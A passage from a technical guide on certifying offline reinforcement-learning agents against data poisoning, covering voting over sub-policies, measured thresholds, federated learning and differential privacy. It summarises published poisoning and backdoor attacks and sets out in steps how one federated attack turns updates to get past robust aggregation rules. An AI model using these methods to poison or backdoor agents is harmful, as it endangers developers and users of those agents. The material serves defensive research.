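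When the training data are split without overlap, the calculation uses a variable z_i for each classifier, equal to 1 if the attacker corrupts classifier i and 0 otherwise. The sum of the z_i can't exceed K. Ignoring ties, the prediction for an image changes from class a to some class b if

n_a − Σ z_i · 1[i votes for a] < n_b + Σ z_i · 1[i does not vote for b]

The left side is what remains of a's votes, and the right side is the most votes b can have. The program maximizes the number of predictions that the z_i change. The same z_i appear in the condition for every image, so the attacker must use one set for all of them.

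Chen and colleagues measured the difference on Electricity, a dataset with two classes and 10,000 test items. With 20 classifiers and one corrupted, separate certificates left 142 predictions open to attack. The collective calculation showed that no single attack could change more than 85.

The collective calculation's advantage over separate certificates shrinks as the attacker's budget grows. On CIFAR-10 with 100 classifiers, the collective calculation gave a limit of 1,863 changed predictions when five classifiers were corrupted, compared with 2,315 from separate certificates. With 25 corrupted classifiers, the limits were 7,013 and 7,407. Chen and colleagues explain that a larger budget gives the attacker many more sets of classifiers to choose from, so one of them is likely to change most of the vulnerable predictions.

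The exact problem is NP-hard. For the image datasets, Chen and colleagues divided the test set into batches, found the worst attack on each batch, and added up the results. This again lets the attacker choose a new attack for each batch, so the guarantee is valid but weaker than the exact one. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, it was still better than the guarantee from running the solver on the whole test set, where the solver ran out of time.

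The method doesn't transfer directly to an agent because the test images are fixed in advance, whereas the states in an episode depend on which actions the attacker has already changed. A developer could instead add the commitment to COPA-Search. Each branch would keep a list of the sets of K sub-policies that could have produced all its actions so far, and the search would drop the branch when the list became empty. In the car example with K = 1, the list is {0, 1} after the car drives on once, {0} after it does so twice, and empty after a third time. The search would discard the crash and give the correct bound of 1.

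Checking every possible set takes little compute when the budget K is small. With 50 sub-policies, there are 50 possible sets for K = 1 and 1,225 for K = 2. For K = 16 there are about 4.9 trillion, so the developer would need an integer program like Chen and colleagues' to check whether any set still fits a branch.

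## Read the measured thresholds and compare them with real attacks

The formulas compute thresholds from votes, but only experiments can show how far trained sub-policies agree. Wu and colleagues published the first measurements in 2022, for Freeway, Breakout and the driving simulator Highway. They trained the sub-policies with DQN, which estimates each action's expected return, and with QR-DQN and C51, which estimate the full distribution of returns. They split the data into 30 or 50 parts, and for Highway also into 100.

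For each combination, the agent played 20 episodes of at most 1,000 steps in the Atari games and 30 steps in Highway. The table gives the average threshold per step for 50 sub-policies trained with DQN, and the return the same agents earned without an attack.

| | Single policy | Per-state vote | Fixed window (W = 4) | Variable window (W_max = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: threshold | 0 | 16.78 | 17.16 | 16.88 |
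| Freeway: return | 12.00 | 10.95 | 11.65 | 11.90 |
| Breakout: threshold | 0 | 2.07 | 1.92 | 1.55 |
| Breakout: return | 97.60 | 60.25 | 14.95 | 45.00 |
| Highway: threshold | 0 | 7.16 | 6.27 | 6.32 |
| Highway: return | 28.90 | 29.05 | 13.43 | 22.51 |

The single policy has a threshold of 0 because the analysis assumes that one forged trajectory is enough to control it. Under the per-state vote, an attacker in Freeway has to corrupt about 18 of the 50 sub-policies to change an average action. This threshold corresponds to a vote of roughly 42 to 8. The attacker needs to corrupt three sub-policies in Breakout and eight in Highway.

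Going from 30 sub-policies to 50 raised the average threshold of the per-state vote from 9.90 to 16.78 in Freeway, from 1.08 to 2.07 in Breakout and from 4.38 to 7.16 in Highway. In Freeway and Highway, the threshold grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of voters, so the sub-policies agreed about as much as before, although each had learned from 40% less data. Returns didn't fall when the number of sub-policies increased.

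The choice of training algorithm mattered less. Wu and colleagues conclude that QR-DQN and C51 usually give more robust agents than DQN, but their averages only partly support this. With 50 sub-policies and the per-state vote, the three algorithms are within 0.04 of each other in Freeway. In Highway, C51 has the highest threshold (7.95), but QR-DQN has a lower one than DQN in five of the six settings. Only the randomness in the game varies across the 20 runs, and the same sub-policies presumably played all of them. A gap of one or two trajectories between algorithms could therefore come from how one set of sub-policies happened to train. In Freeway, a few sub-policies failed to learn the game.

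### A window helps in Freeway and ruins the agent elsewhere

In Freeway, where the best action seldom changes, the fixed window helped slightly, raising the threshold by 0.4 and the return by 0.7. The highest Freeway return in the experiments, 12.80, came from QR-DQN with a window of four steps.

In the other two environments, the same window cut the return by more than half in Highway and by three quarters in Breakout. Shortening the window to W = 2 does not solve the problem, since the return still fell to 16.63 in Highway and 37.90 in Breakout. The worst Highway agent, with 30 sub-policies trained by C51 and a window of four, changed its action at only 18% of steps and earned a return of 9.36.

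With 30 DQN sub-policies in Breakout, the fixed window raised the average threshold from 1.08 to 1.28 while the return fell from 58.65 to 13.50, so the higher threshold protected worse actions. A developer who looked only at thresholds could miss this drop in return.

Wu and colleagues cite as an advantage of windows that Breakout returns varied much less from run to run, with the standard deviation falling from 32 under the per-state vote to 7 under the fixed window. But the average return fell by about the same proportion, so the fixed-window agent was hardly steadier relative to its average score. The variable window does better on this measure, with a standard deviation of 13 on an average return of 45. In Highway, both windows made the returns far more variable, and Wu and colleagues leave the reason open. Perhaps a car that reacts late sometimes avoids a collision and sometimes crashes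 early.

The variable window was meant to remove the need to choose W. It limited the damage to the return, but it had the lowest threshold of the three rules in Breakout and was no better than the fixed window in Highway. Windows improved COPA-Search's lower bounds on the return in Freeway but not in the other two environments, and here too the variable window sometimes did worse than the fixed one. Wu and colleagues suspect that the manipulable window length and the looser possible action sets are the cause.

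On these results, the per-state vote is the sensible default. It didn't lower the return in Highway, and lowered it by about one point in Freeway. Its effect in Breakout is unclear because the single policy's returns averaged 98 with a standard deviation of 117, and 20 runs are too few to establish that the vote's average of 60 is worse. A developer who wants a window should first compare clean returns with and without it, and consider thresholds only if the return stays about as high with the window. Even then, a window is a poor choice for an agent that may have to brake suddenly.

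### The average hides the weakest steps

An attacker who needs to change only one action will pick the step where that is easiest. Episodes with the same average threshold can have very different thresholds at that step. For example, a 30-step Highway episode with an average threshold of 7.2 could have a threshold of about 7 at every step, or 24 at nine steps and 0 at the other 21.

Freeway's high average has the same weakness. With 50 sub-policies, a threshold can't exceed 25, so an average of 16.78 implies only that at least 67% of the steps have a threshold above 0. The true share is probably much higher.

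Wu and colleagues therefore also plot the stability ratio, the share of steps whose threshold is at least K. The average threshold is the sum of the stability ratios for K = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For example, if every step has a threshold of at least 1, 60% have at least 2 and none reaches 3, the average is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. If the attacker's budget is known, the stability ratio at that budget is more useful than the average, because it is the share of steps the attacker certainly can't change.

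Neither number reflects how much each step matters, but a developer with a simulator can check this directly by sorting the steps by threshold, going back to each of the weakest, making the agent take the runner-up action there, and measuring the return. This takes one replay per step, far less than a full search, but it finds only the losses that a single changed action can cause.

The measurements also cover only the early part of a game. Atari episodes can last tens of thousands of steps, and a threshold measured over the first thousand steps of Breakout may not hold once the wall of bricks has gaps.

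All the episodes came from ordinary play, but a backdoor takes effect in states that contain its trigger. The vote on a screen with the trigger may be much closer than the vote on the same screen without it. The formulas apply to states with the trigger too, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't produce those states to count the votes.

### Why the guarantee stops at 25 trajectories

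The largest threshold at any step in Freeway was about 0.02% of the dataset's 121,892 trajectories. In Breakout, with 209,049 trajectories, it was about 0.01%. Both figures correspond to about 25 trajectories, half the number of sub-policies. An attacker who controls more than half the voters wins any vote, however well the others have learned. With 50 sub-policies, the threshold is thus at most 25, and with 30 it is at most 15. (When the Freeway agent moves up, the maximum is 24, because doing nothing wins ties.)

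So the percentage depends on the size of the dataset and isn't a property of the game. If there were ten times as many Freeway trajectories, split into 50 parts, the ceiling would still be 25 trajectories, but that would be only 0.002% of the data. Wu and colleagues defend their low percentage by comparing it with Levine and Feizi's image classifiers, which withstood 20 inserted images, or 0.05% of the data, on a set of traffic signs. They suggest that certifying against poisoning may be intrinsically difficult. The comparison doesn't show this for Freeway, where the average threshold was already two thirds of the ceiling. Breakout, at 8% of the ceiling, is a better example of a difficult task.

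An attacker who forges 1% of the Freeway data forges 1,219 trajectories. A guarantee against that many forgeries requires at least 2,438 sub-policies, even if the vote is unanimous. Each sub-policy would then train on about 50 trajectories, which is probably too few to learn the game well.

More sub-policies also take more computing. In the Atari experiments, every policy trained for 50 rounds of a million samples each, whether it learned from the whole dataset or from a fiftieth of it, so an agent with 50 sub-policies took 50 times as much training as a single policy. It also ran more slowly. In Breakout, an episode took 108 seconds under the variable-window vote, against 2 for a single policy. In Freeway, the time rose from 2.5 seconds to 79, or 79 milliseconds for each of the 1,000 decisions. That is fast enough for many purposes but not for a robot that has to act 50 times a second. The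 sub-policies don't depend on each other, so a developer can cut the delay by running them in parallel on several processors.

### What attacks on single learners have achieved

The thresholds are based on the assumption that one forged trajectory gives the attacker control of a sub-policy. Published attacks show how much poisoning an attacker needs in practice, though nearly all of them target agents with a single policy.

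*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) was among the first to study poisoning of agents that learn from a fixed dataset. The attacker changes only the rewards and tries to make the agent learn a particular policy while keeping the total change small. The paper tested this on two methods that are simple by today's standards. One estimates the environment from a table of counts, and the other is the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method in control engineering. A year later, TrojDRL planted backdoors in neural-network agents during online learning. According to *UBA-ORL* (2026), itself a backdoor attack on offline learners, BAFFLE was the first to plant such backdoors through the dataset alone.

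Later attacks need to change less of the data than BAFFLE, which changed 10%. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports an attack that alters 1% of a dataset, changing the recorded states and actions by at most 5%. It aims to lower the return by making rare but important behaviour disappear from the recordings. The experiments covered three simulated walking robots and a driving simulator, with four learning algorithms. Returns fell by 83% on average, and by 90% if the attacker first trained an agent on the clean data and used it to choose the targets. Without that extra step, the driving agents lost somewhat less than the average, at 68%. Agents that learned purely by imitation were not protected.

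The same paper tested an attacker who could see and alter only 1% of a walking-robot dataset. The attack still cut the return by 70%, compared with 86% with full access. A standard anomaly detector did no better on poisoned data than on clean data.

How much damage an attack does depends on the learner. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* limits the total size of the changes instead of the number of altered records, and concentrates them where they affect learning most. It tests CQL, which assigns low values to actions rarely seen in the data, and IQL, which avoids estimating the value of unseen actions. At its most damaging setting, on one of the walking robots, the attack cut CQL's return by 82% and IQL's by 33%. Random noise at the same setting lowered CQL's return by only 15%, so most of the harm to CQL came from the attack's design.

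Algorithms that distrust unusual actions weaken some backdoors, because they give a low value estimate to a forged action that looks out of place. In *CS-GBA*, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed an attack to get past this defense by keeping the forged records within the normal range of the data and concentrating on the most influential ones. They report high success rates against these algorithms after changing 5% of the data, with normal performance when the trigger is absent. Such attacks can also work without rewards. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* describes itself as the first study of dataset poisoning for policies learned from demonstrations alone.

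### What these percentages mean for a vote

A 50-voter agent's guarantee covers none of these attacks. One per cent of the Freeway trajectories is about fifty times the ceiling. The attacks also edit existing records, so each altered trajectory adds 2 to the poisoning size.

Real attacks also spread their changes widely. Suppose an attacker alters 1% of the steps in 1,000-step recordings, in blocks of five, for an average of two blocks per recording. If the blocks fall at random, about 86% of the recordings contain at least one. Every part of the data then contains altered recordings, so all 50 sub-policies count as corrupted and the certificate gives no protection.

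Splitting the data doesn't dilute such an attack. If 1% of the whole dataset is poisoned and the hash spreads the trajectories evenly, about 1% of each part is poisoned too, and each sub-policy has less clean data to learn from than a single policy would.

An attacker who knows the hash could do better by concentrating on a few parts. Suppose, as a rough guide, that controlling a learner takes a fixed fraction f of its training data. With N trajectories in u parts, controlling m sub-policies then takes

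m × f × N / u

trajectories. For Freeway with 50 parts, f = 1% gives about 24 trajectories for each sub-policy. Changing an average action takes 18 sub-policies, so the attacker needs about 440 forged trajectories. The certificate rules out success only up to about 17.

By the same reckoning, controlling a single policy trained on all the data would take about 1,220 trajectories. The attacker never needs to control many more than half of the sub-policies, so if f is the same for large and small datasets, the voting agent takes less poisoning to control than the single policy. The advantage of voting is that the developer can prove that an average action stays the same with up to 17 forged trajectories, while no such proof is available for the single policy.

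The assumption that f is constant has some support from a related field. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* surveys attacks on agents that learn from human preferences, and cites a proof that an attacker who adds false comparisons must add a number proportional to the size of the dataset. But the value of 1% comes from attacks on robots, and those attacks have a different aim. They make an agent perform badly, which is easier than making it take a chosen action in a chosen state. Eighteen sub-policies that have each learned to play badly may vote for different actions, and then the margin shrinks by much less than in the worst case.

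### Learners that resist some attacks

The proof that the thresholds are tight uses a learner that follows any single record whose reward is large enough. Recent theory shows that some learners and tasks are very different.

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, work out exactly when an attacker can impose a policy by falsifying rewards in a *linear MDP*. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of a task with states, actions and rewards. In a linear MDP, a list of features φ(s, a) describes each action in each state. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, φ(s, a)·θ, and the probabilities of the next states are also linear in them.

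Their attacker watches an agent that learns online over T episodes and can alter each reward before the agent receives it. The cost of the attack is the sum of all the alterations. The attack counts as successful if the agent follows the attacker's policy in all but a vanishing share of the episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than T. To find out whether this is possible, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues look for false reward weights θ† that meet three conditions:

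1. In every state the attacker's policy visits, its action has a higher expected return than any other action, by a gap of at least ε.
2. The false weights give the attacker's actions their true rewards.
3. The weights are no larger than the model allows.

The largest possible ε can be computed with a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently. The attack is possible if and only if that ε is positive. The second condition limits how much the attacker has to change in total, because the attacker changes nothing when the agent does what the attacker wants, and an agent that learns well soon does what the attacker wants nearly always.

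A case with one state, two actions and one feature shows how an attack can fail. The attacker's action has a feature value of 0.5 and the other action has 1. The true weight is 0.6, so the rewards are 0.3 and 0.6. The attacker must keep the weight at 0.6 to leave the 0.3 reward unchanged, so the other action still earns 0.6. The largest gap in favor of the attacker's action is therefore −0.3, which makes the attack impossible within the permitted amount of poisoning. If each action had its own feature, the attacker could lower the second reward without changing the first.

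Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call tasks of the first kind intrinsically robust. Forcing the attacker's policy on these tasks takes an amount of tampering that grows in proportion to T, even against a standard algorithm with no defences. They tested the prediction on three simulated control tasks, using linear approximations learned by a neural network. The attacker's policy took hold in 97–100% of the cases where the theory predicted success, and the attack failed in 88–93% of the cases where it predicted failure. The prediction is therefore not a guarantee, and they say that it may not carry over to the original, non-linear task.

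The result doesn't apply directly to a voting agent trained on a fixed dataset, because it involves a single learner and an attacker who adjusts the rewards throughout training. But it contradicts the idea that a false reward can always produce any action, a possibility the vote-counting formulas have to allow for.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* goes one step further and counts the changes an attacker needs. It studies a simple class of policies trained on pairwise comparisons, where the attacker reverses some of the labels. Training ends where the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the loss fastest, is zero. At the attacker's target policy the clean gradient is some other vector, g. Each reversed label shifts the gradient by a fixed vector of length at most 2β, where β is a setting of the training algorithm. To cancel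 g exactly, the attacker must reverse at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

labels. If g has length 30 and β is 0.1, that is 150 labels. A bound like this for a single sub-policy would let a developer replace "one forged trajectory" in the threat model with a larger number. Nobody appears to have derived one for DQN.

### Attacks tested on a vote

Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, attacked an agent that decides by majority vote. In their setting, many participants train policies together without sharing their recordings, by sending updates to a central server that combines them. Malicious participants can poison their own recordings or send false updates. Fang and colleagues designed an attack that defeated earlier rules meant to withstand this when combining updates, including one made specifically for reinforcement learning.

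Their defence is much like the one in COPA, except that the hash assigns whole participants to groups by their identity. Each group trains one policy, and the finished policies vote on every action. (For continuous actions such as a steering angle, the agent takes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the proposals.)

Fang and colleagues tested five attacks on three small control tasks. When the groups used a robust rule for combining updates, the voting agent under attack earned nearly as much reward as an ordinary agent with no attacker. However, their own attack aims to push a group's combined update as far off course as possible, whereas the worst-case attacker in the proofs selects the groups whose votes are closest and makes them agree on one wrong action. The results therefore show that voting can stop attacks designed for a single policy, but not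 how well it would withstand an attack designed for the vote.

No one seems to have published an experiment that adds forged trajectories to the training data of an agent like those of Wu and colleagues and measures the effect on its actions. For Freeway, it is therefore unknown whether changing an average action takes 18 forged trajectories, 440 or several thousand. Most known attacks were not designed to beat a vote, so a developer should not assume a larger figure than the certificate gives just because those attacks are less efficient than the worst case.

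A small experiment could answer part of this. The sub-policies train separately, so a researcher could add forged trajectories to one part of the training data, retrain only that sub-policy, and count the states on which its vote changes. Repeating this with 1, 10 and 100 trajectories would show how much DQN differs from the learner in the proofs. Testing whether an attacker could then make 18 such sub-policies vote for the same wrong action at the right moment would take a much larger experiment.

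## Strengthen the vote

A developer can raise the thresholds by adding sub-policies, but each one then has less data to learn from. Write m for the vote margin as a share of all votes. Ignoring ties and rounding, the threshold of a per-state vote is

K̄ ≈ u × m / 2

so doubling u helps only if m falls by less than half. A Freeway vote of 42 to 8 among 50 sub-policies has m = 0.68 and a threshold of about 17. With 100 sub-policies, each would learn from about 1,200 trajectories instead of 2,400, and the threshold would rise as long as the vote stayed more one-sided than 67 to 33.

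### How many sub-policies?

Going from 30 parts to 50 hardly changed m in Freeway, so the developer could probably go further. Wu and colleagues also trained 100 sub-policies for Highway, but their paper gives neither average thresholds nor returns for them. Image classifiers show what happens when the parts become very small. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, report these results for an ordinary vote on CIFAR-10:

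| | 50 parts | 250 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Training images per part | 1,000 | 200 |
| Average accuracy of a single classifier | 56.15% | 35.21% |
| Accuracy of the vote without an attack | 70.15% | 55.84% |
| Correct and certified against 10 added or removed images | 46.44% | 44.31% |
| Correct and certified against 20 | 19.36% | 34.01% |
| Correct and certified against 50 | 0% | 13.55% |

The finer split lowers accuracy by 14 points and is better only against an attacker who can change more than about ten images. On traffic signs, even 100 parts were too many. Each part had about 400 images for 43 kinds of sign, and the share certified against 15 changed images was 30%, compared with 64% for 50 parts.

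For an attacker's budget of K, the developer needs u ≈ 2K/m sub-policies. With Freeway's m of about 0.67, a budget of 16 needs 48 sub-policies and a budget of 50 needs about 150, if sub-policies trained on 800 trajectories still agree as well. The developer can test this by training ten sub-policies on parts of that size before training the other 140. This trial should use trusted recordings, since choosing u on poisoned data carries the same risk as tuning any other shared setting on it.

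Some sub-policies may fail to learn at all, as a few did in Freeway. The developer can discard them without losing the guarantee, provided that the pass mark is fixed in advance and every sub-policy is tested in a simulator the attacker can't tamper with. Whether a sub-policy votes then depends only on its own part of the data, so one forged trajectory still shifts the margin by at most two. If three of the eight votes for waiting came from failed sub-policies, discarding them would raise the threshold from 16 to 18.

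Adding sub-policies raises the threshold the developer can prove, but it doesn't change the assumptions about the attacker and may do little against real attacks. Suppose again that an attacker must forge 1% of a sub-policy's training data to control it. With 50 sub-policies, changing an average Freeway action takes about 440 forged trajectories. With 30, the attacker has to corrupt only 11 sub-policies, but each one takes more forgeries, so the total is about the same, at 450.

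A drop in the returns of individual sub-policies is the first sign that the parts are too small. The agent's own return is less sensitive because the vote offsets some of the damage. On CIFAR-10, the average classifier lost 21 points of accuracy while the vote lost 14.

### Training sets that overlap

Finite Aggregation, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, gives each training item to several voters instead of one. It has two settings, k and d, and works as follows:

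1. A hash divides the data into k × d small parts.
2. A fixed rule copies each small part into d of the k × d training sets, so that every set receives d small parts.
3. The developer trains one model on each set, and all k × d models vote.

With k = 50 and d = 16, there are 800 models, each trained on about a fiftieth of the data, as in a plain split into 50 parts. A forged item reaches 16 of the 800 models, which is also a fiftieth. But the attacker can't choose those 16 individually, and some may already vote for the action the attacker wants, so corrupting those ones gains the attacker nothing.

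The certificate works like the one for the fixed-window vote, except that the developer adds up the strengths of small parts instead of the swings of single voters. The strength of a small part is the sum of the swings of the d voters that learn from it. A voter's swing is 2 if it supports the leading action, 0 if it supports the rival and 1 if it supports any other action.

Under a plain split, a 5 to 2 vote among seven sub-policies gives a threshold of 1. With k = 7 and d = 7, the 49 sub-policies might vote 35 to 14. If every small part feeds five supporters of the leading action and two of the rival, each forged trajectory shifts the margin by at most 10. Two forged trajectories shift it by at most 20, which can't overcome the margin of 21, so the threshold is 2.

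That example is as favourable as possible, because the dissenters are spread perfectly evenly. In general, the average strength is d(1 + m) and the margin is kdm, so the threshold can't exceed

k × m / (1 + m)

For a vote of 42 to 8, this limit is 20, compared with about 17 for the plain split. For a vote of 27 to 23, it is 3 instead of 2. For a unanimous vote, it is 25 with either method, so overlapping sets don't raise the maximum above half the number of parts.

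The measured gains are modest. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, Wang and colleagues certified 50.31% of test images against 10 changed images, up from 46.44%. The share certified against 20 changed images rose by only half a percentage point. Accuracy without an attack stayed the same. Their largest gain on any dataset was 4.77 percentage points.

Training takes d times as much computing. An agent with k = 50 and d = 32 has 1,600 sub-policies. At the speed of Wu and colleagues' variable-window agent, it would take about two and a half seconds to choose one Freeway action, unless the developer ran the sub-policies in parallel.

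The method should be easy to apply to an agent because it needs only each sub-policy's chosen action, so policies that output action values need no changes. The attacker's budget is still measured in trajectories, but one forged trajectory now corrupts d sub-policies, so the developer can no longer treat the budget as the number of corrupted sub-policies.

The strengths also show when the method isn't working. If the strongest small parts feed only supporters of the leading action, their strength is 2d and the threshold is no higher than under a plain split. With k = 50 and d = 16 on CIFAR-10, the finer calculation raised the threshold for 23% of test images, nearly always by one.

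### A second round between the top two

In an ordinary vote, sub-policies that favour an action outside the top two don't affect which of those two wins. *Run-Off Election* adds a second round so that they do. In the first round, every sub-policy votes for the action it scores highest. In the second, every sub-policy votes for whichever of the top two actions it scores higher.

For an agent, each sub-policy must therefore rank the actions, not just pick one. DQN can rank them by its estimated values, and QR-DQN and C51 by the averages of their estimated distributions. A purchased policy that returns only an action can't take part. Since the second round uses only the order of the two values, a corrupted sub-policy gains no extra influence by assigning its action an extremely high value. If the agent averaged the values instead, a single extreme value could determine the agent's action.

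Take the Freeway vote of 31 for up, 14 for waiting and 5 for down, which has a threshold of 8 under the per-state vote. Suppose the five prefer up to waiting, and the 14 prefer up to down. The second round is then 36 to 14, and an attacker who wants the chicken to wait has to corrupt 11 sub-policies. The certificate also has to cover two other routes:

- The attacker could knock up out in the first round, by getting both waiting and down ahead of it.
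- The attacker could get down past waiting into the second round and make it win there.

Both take more than 11 corrupted sub-policies here, so the threshold is 10.

The result depends on the second choices. If a car is coming, the 14 sub-policies that vote to wait may rank stepping back above stepping forward. Up would then beat down by only 31 to 19. By the published formula, the attacker must corrupt at least five sub-policies for down to overtake waiting and at least seven for down to defeat up. The larger number sets the threshold at 6, which is lower than without a second round.

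In fact, the attacker needs to switch nine votes. Switching seven votes from up to down gives down only 12 first-round votes against 14 for waiting, so the attacker must also switch two votes from waiting to down. The formula doesn't account for this because it checks the two requirements separately. With three actions, a developer could find the exact number by searching directly for the smallest attack.

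On images, adding the second round to a plain split raised the certified share by up to 3.14 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.73 on MNIST, with no extra training. For 250 parts of CIFAR-10, training took about three hours on one graphics processor, compared with 47 for Finite Aggregation with d = 16. Adding the second round to Finite Aggregation with those settings raised the share certified against 50 changed images from 15.79% to 20.52%.

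*Run-Off Election* also tests improving each voter by training several models on the same part from different random seeds and averaging their scores into one vote. This is safe because a forged item already counts as corrupting the whole part. For an agent, averaging might compensate for sub-policies that failed because of an unlucky seed.

With 50 parts, 32 models per part and a second round, the paper's method certified 47.61% of CIFAR-10 images against 20 changes, compared with 19.93% for Finite Aggregation using the same training compute. The 47.61% figure needs confirmation, because the result with 16 models per part was 27.47%, and on traffic signs going from 16 to 32 made almost no difference.

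A second round would probably help an agent less than it helped these classifiers, because the classifiers choose among at least ten classes. With two actions, the second round repeats the first. With three or four, few votes go to actions outside the top two. A sub-policy may also rank the actions it didn't choose poorly, especially if its part of the data rarely includes them. Both papers tested only image classifiers, and neither Wu and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues use either method in their agents.

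The attacker's budget means the same as before, although a corrupted sub-policy now controls a whole ranking. A drop in the clean return would show that the second choices are unreliable. To look for the cause, the developer can list the states where the second round overturns the first and replay them with each action.

### When outsiders train the policy

In each round of federated reinforcement learning, a central server sends the current shared policy to the participants. Each participant runs the policy in its own environment and returns an update, which is a list of proposed changes to the policy's parameters. The server combines the updates and starts the next round.

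If the server simply averages the updates, one participant can outweigh all the others by sending a very large one. Servers can instead use the median of each parameter, or drop the most extreme values before averaging. FedPG-BR, a rule designed for reinforcement learning, rejects updates whose direction or length is far from the median and combines the rest with an update from the server's own trials.

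The attack by Fang and colleagues gets past these rules by turning the combined update in a wrong direction. Earlier attacks had tried to move it as far as possible, but a large change can leave the direction nearly the same. In every round, the attacker does the following:

1. Work out the combined update the server would compute without an attack, and scale it to length 1.
2. Add a push that opposes the participants' average update, and adjust its size, step by step, to turn the server's result as far as possible.
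3. Adjust the length of the false update in the same way, and send it from every malicious participant.

The deviation in each round is small, but over many rounds the policy drifts towards a bad solution. With 9 of 30 participants malicious, the attack cut FedPG-BR's return from 500 to 101.4 on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. An attacker who saw only the malicious participants' updates still cut it to 242.6. On Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the median rule's return fell from 219.3 to −33.3.

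Their defence splits participants into separate groups that each train one voting policy, so a malicious participant can affect only one policy. The per-state threshold formula therefore applies, with malicious participants in place of trajectories. Within each group, the server combines the updates using one of the rules above. Participants do no extra work because each belongs to only one group, but each policy learns from fewer participants.

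With five groups, the formula can guarantee an action against at most two malicious participants. The experiments used nine, and the voting agent with FedPG-BR still earned the maximum reward of 500 on Cart Pole. It also remained robust with 12 malicious participants, and with three or seven groups.

The vote alone can't explain these results. If nine malicious participants are randomly assigned to five groups of six, the chance that three or more groups have none is about 1 in 6,500. Most groups therefore almost certainly had at least one, and the robust rules must have kept some of those groups' policies sound. Attacks still succeeded when the groups used plain averaging, which is consistent with this explanation. The vote presumably helped because the malicious participants were unevenly spread, so the groups with few of them could outvote the others.

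A guarantee against nine malicious participants would require at least 19 groups, even with a unanimous vote. With 30 participants, most groups would have only one or two members, which defeats the purpose of learning together.

The attacker here is stronger than one who forges trajectories, because a malicious participant can send any update in every round. The guarantee depends on an honest server and verified identities. Fang and colleagues point out that honest participants who behave like malicious ones, perhaps because of a faulty sensor, also count towards the limit.

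If a group's policy scores far below the others in a trusted simulator, the group may be poisoned. A policy with a backdoor would pass that test. The experiments didn't test backdoors, because all five attacks aimed only to make the agent perform badly. Work on attacks of this kind continues. For example, *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) deals with federated Q-learning, where participants learn action values together.

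### When the action is a number

Policies that output a steering angle or a force rarely agree exactly, so counting votes doesn't work. Averaging lets a single corrupted policy skew the result. If four policies output 2, 3, 3 and 4 degrees and a corrupted one outputs 40, the average is 10.4. The geometric median, which is the ordinary median when each output is a single number, stays at 3.

Fang and colleagues tested this defense on Inverted Pendulum, a balancing task with a continuous force and a maximum return of 1,000. When malicious participants acted at random, a single policy trained with the trimmed average earned 152.7, while five group policies combined by the geometric median earned 1,000. Attacks succeeded when the agent instead combined the groups' actions by an average or trimmed average.

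The guarantee is weaker than for a vote, because the attacker can always move the action a little. If n′ of the K groups contain a malicious participant (K being the number of groups here) and n′ is less than K/2, the action moves by at most

2w(K − n′) / (K − 2n′)

where w is the largest distance between any group's proposal and the agent's action before the attack. With five groups, this is about 2.7w for one corrupted group and 6w for two. If the proposals were within 2 degrees of the chosen angle, two corrupted groups could turn the wheel by up to 12 degrees.

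For an action that is a single number, a developer can do much better by sorting the proposals, because corrupting n′ of them can move the median by at most n′ places in the sorted list. If the five proposals are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 degrees, the angle stays between 3 and 4 degrees when one group is corrupted, and between 2 and 5 when two are. This bound never exceeds w, but it doesn't extend directly to actions with several numbers, such as steering and braking together.

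A median can also be dangerous without any attack. Suppose 24 of 50 policies steer 20 degrees left around an obstacle, 24 steer 20 degrees right, and two go straight on. The median is straight on, so the agent would hit the obstacle. A large w indicates such a state. In that case, the developer could have the agent divide the angles into a few ranges and vote on the range, which would at least choose a side.

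## Defences that do not rely on a vote

Splitting the data limits how many sub-policies a forged trajectory can affect. A developer can instead train a single agent on all the data and limit how much a forged trajectory can change it. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* does this by adding random noise during training, and uses differential privacy to prove its guarantees.

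### Noise in training

Differential privacy began as a way to publish statistics about people without revealing whether any particular person was in the data. A training procedure M has this property if any one record makes little difference to the policy that comes out. For any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any set S of policies,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less one record can affect the trained policy. Let S be the policies that make the chicken wait on a certain Freeway screen, and suppose ε is 0.1 and δ is 0. If training produces such a policy 20% of the time, one extra record can raise that to at most 22.1%. Ten extra records can raise it to at most 54%, because their effects multiply.

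A record can be a whole trajectory or a single transition. For trajectories, each round of training works like this:

1. Pick each trajectory with a small fixed probability.
2. For each one picked, start from the current parameters, train on that trajectory alone, and note how the parameters changed.
3. If the change is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Average the changes, add random noise in proportion to C and a chosen noise level σ, and update the parameters.

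Step 3 means that a forged reward of a million can't move the parameters further than any other trajectory could. The noise in step 4 then hides most of that movement. For transitions, the method shrinks and adds noise to the gradient instead. (The pseudocode shrinks the gradient of a whole batch, which would let one transition shift it by up to 2C. The developer should shrink each transition's gradient separately.)

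### From noise to guarantees

The developer trains 50 policies in this way, each with different noise. The agent still decides by vote, taking the action most of them choose, but the guarantee doesn't require the policies to be trained on separate data, so a forged trajectory may influence all 50.

Let p_a be the probability that a newly trained policy chooses action a, and p_b the same for a rival. With δ at 0, r changed records can shrink p_a by a factor of at most e^(rε) and raise p_b by the same factor. Action a therefore stays the more likely one as long as

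r < ln(p_a / p_b) / (2ε)

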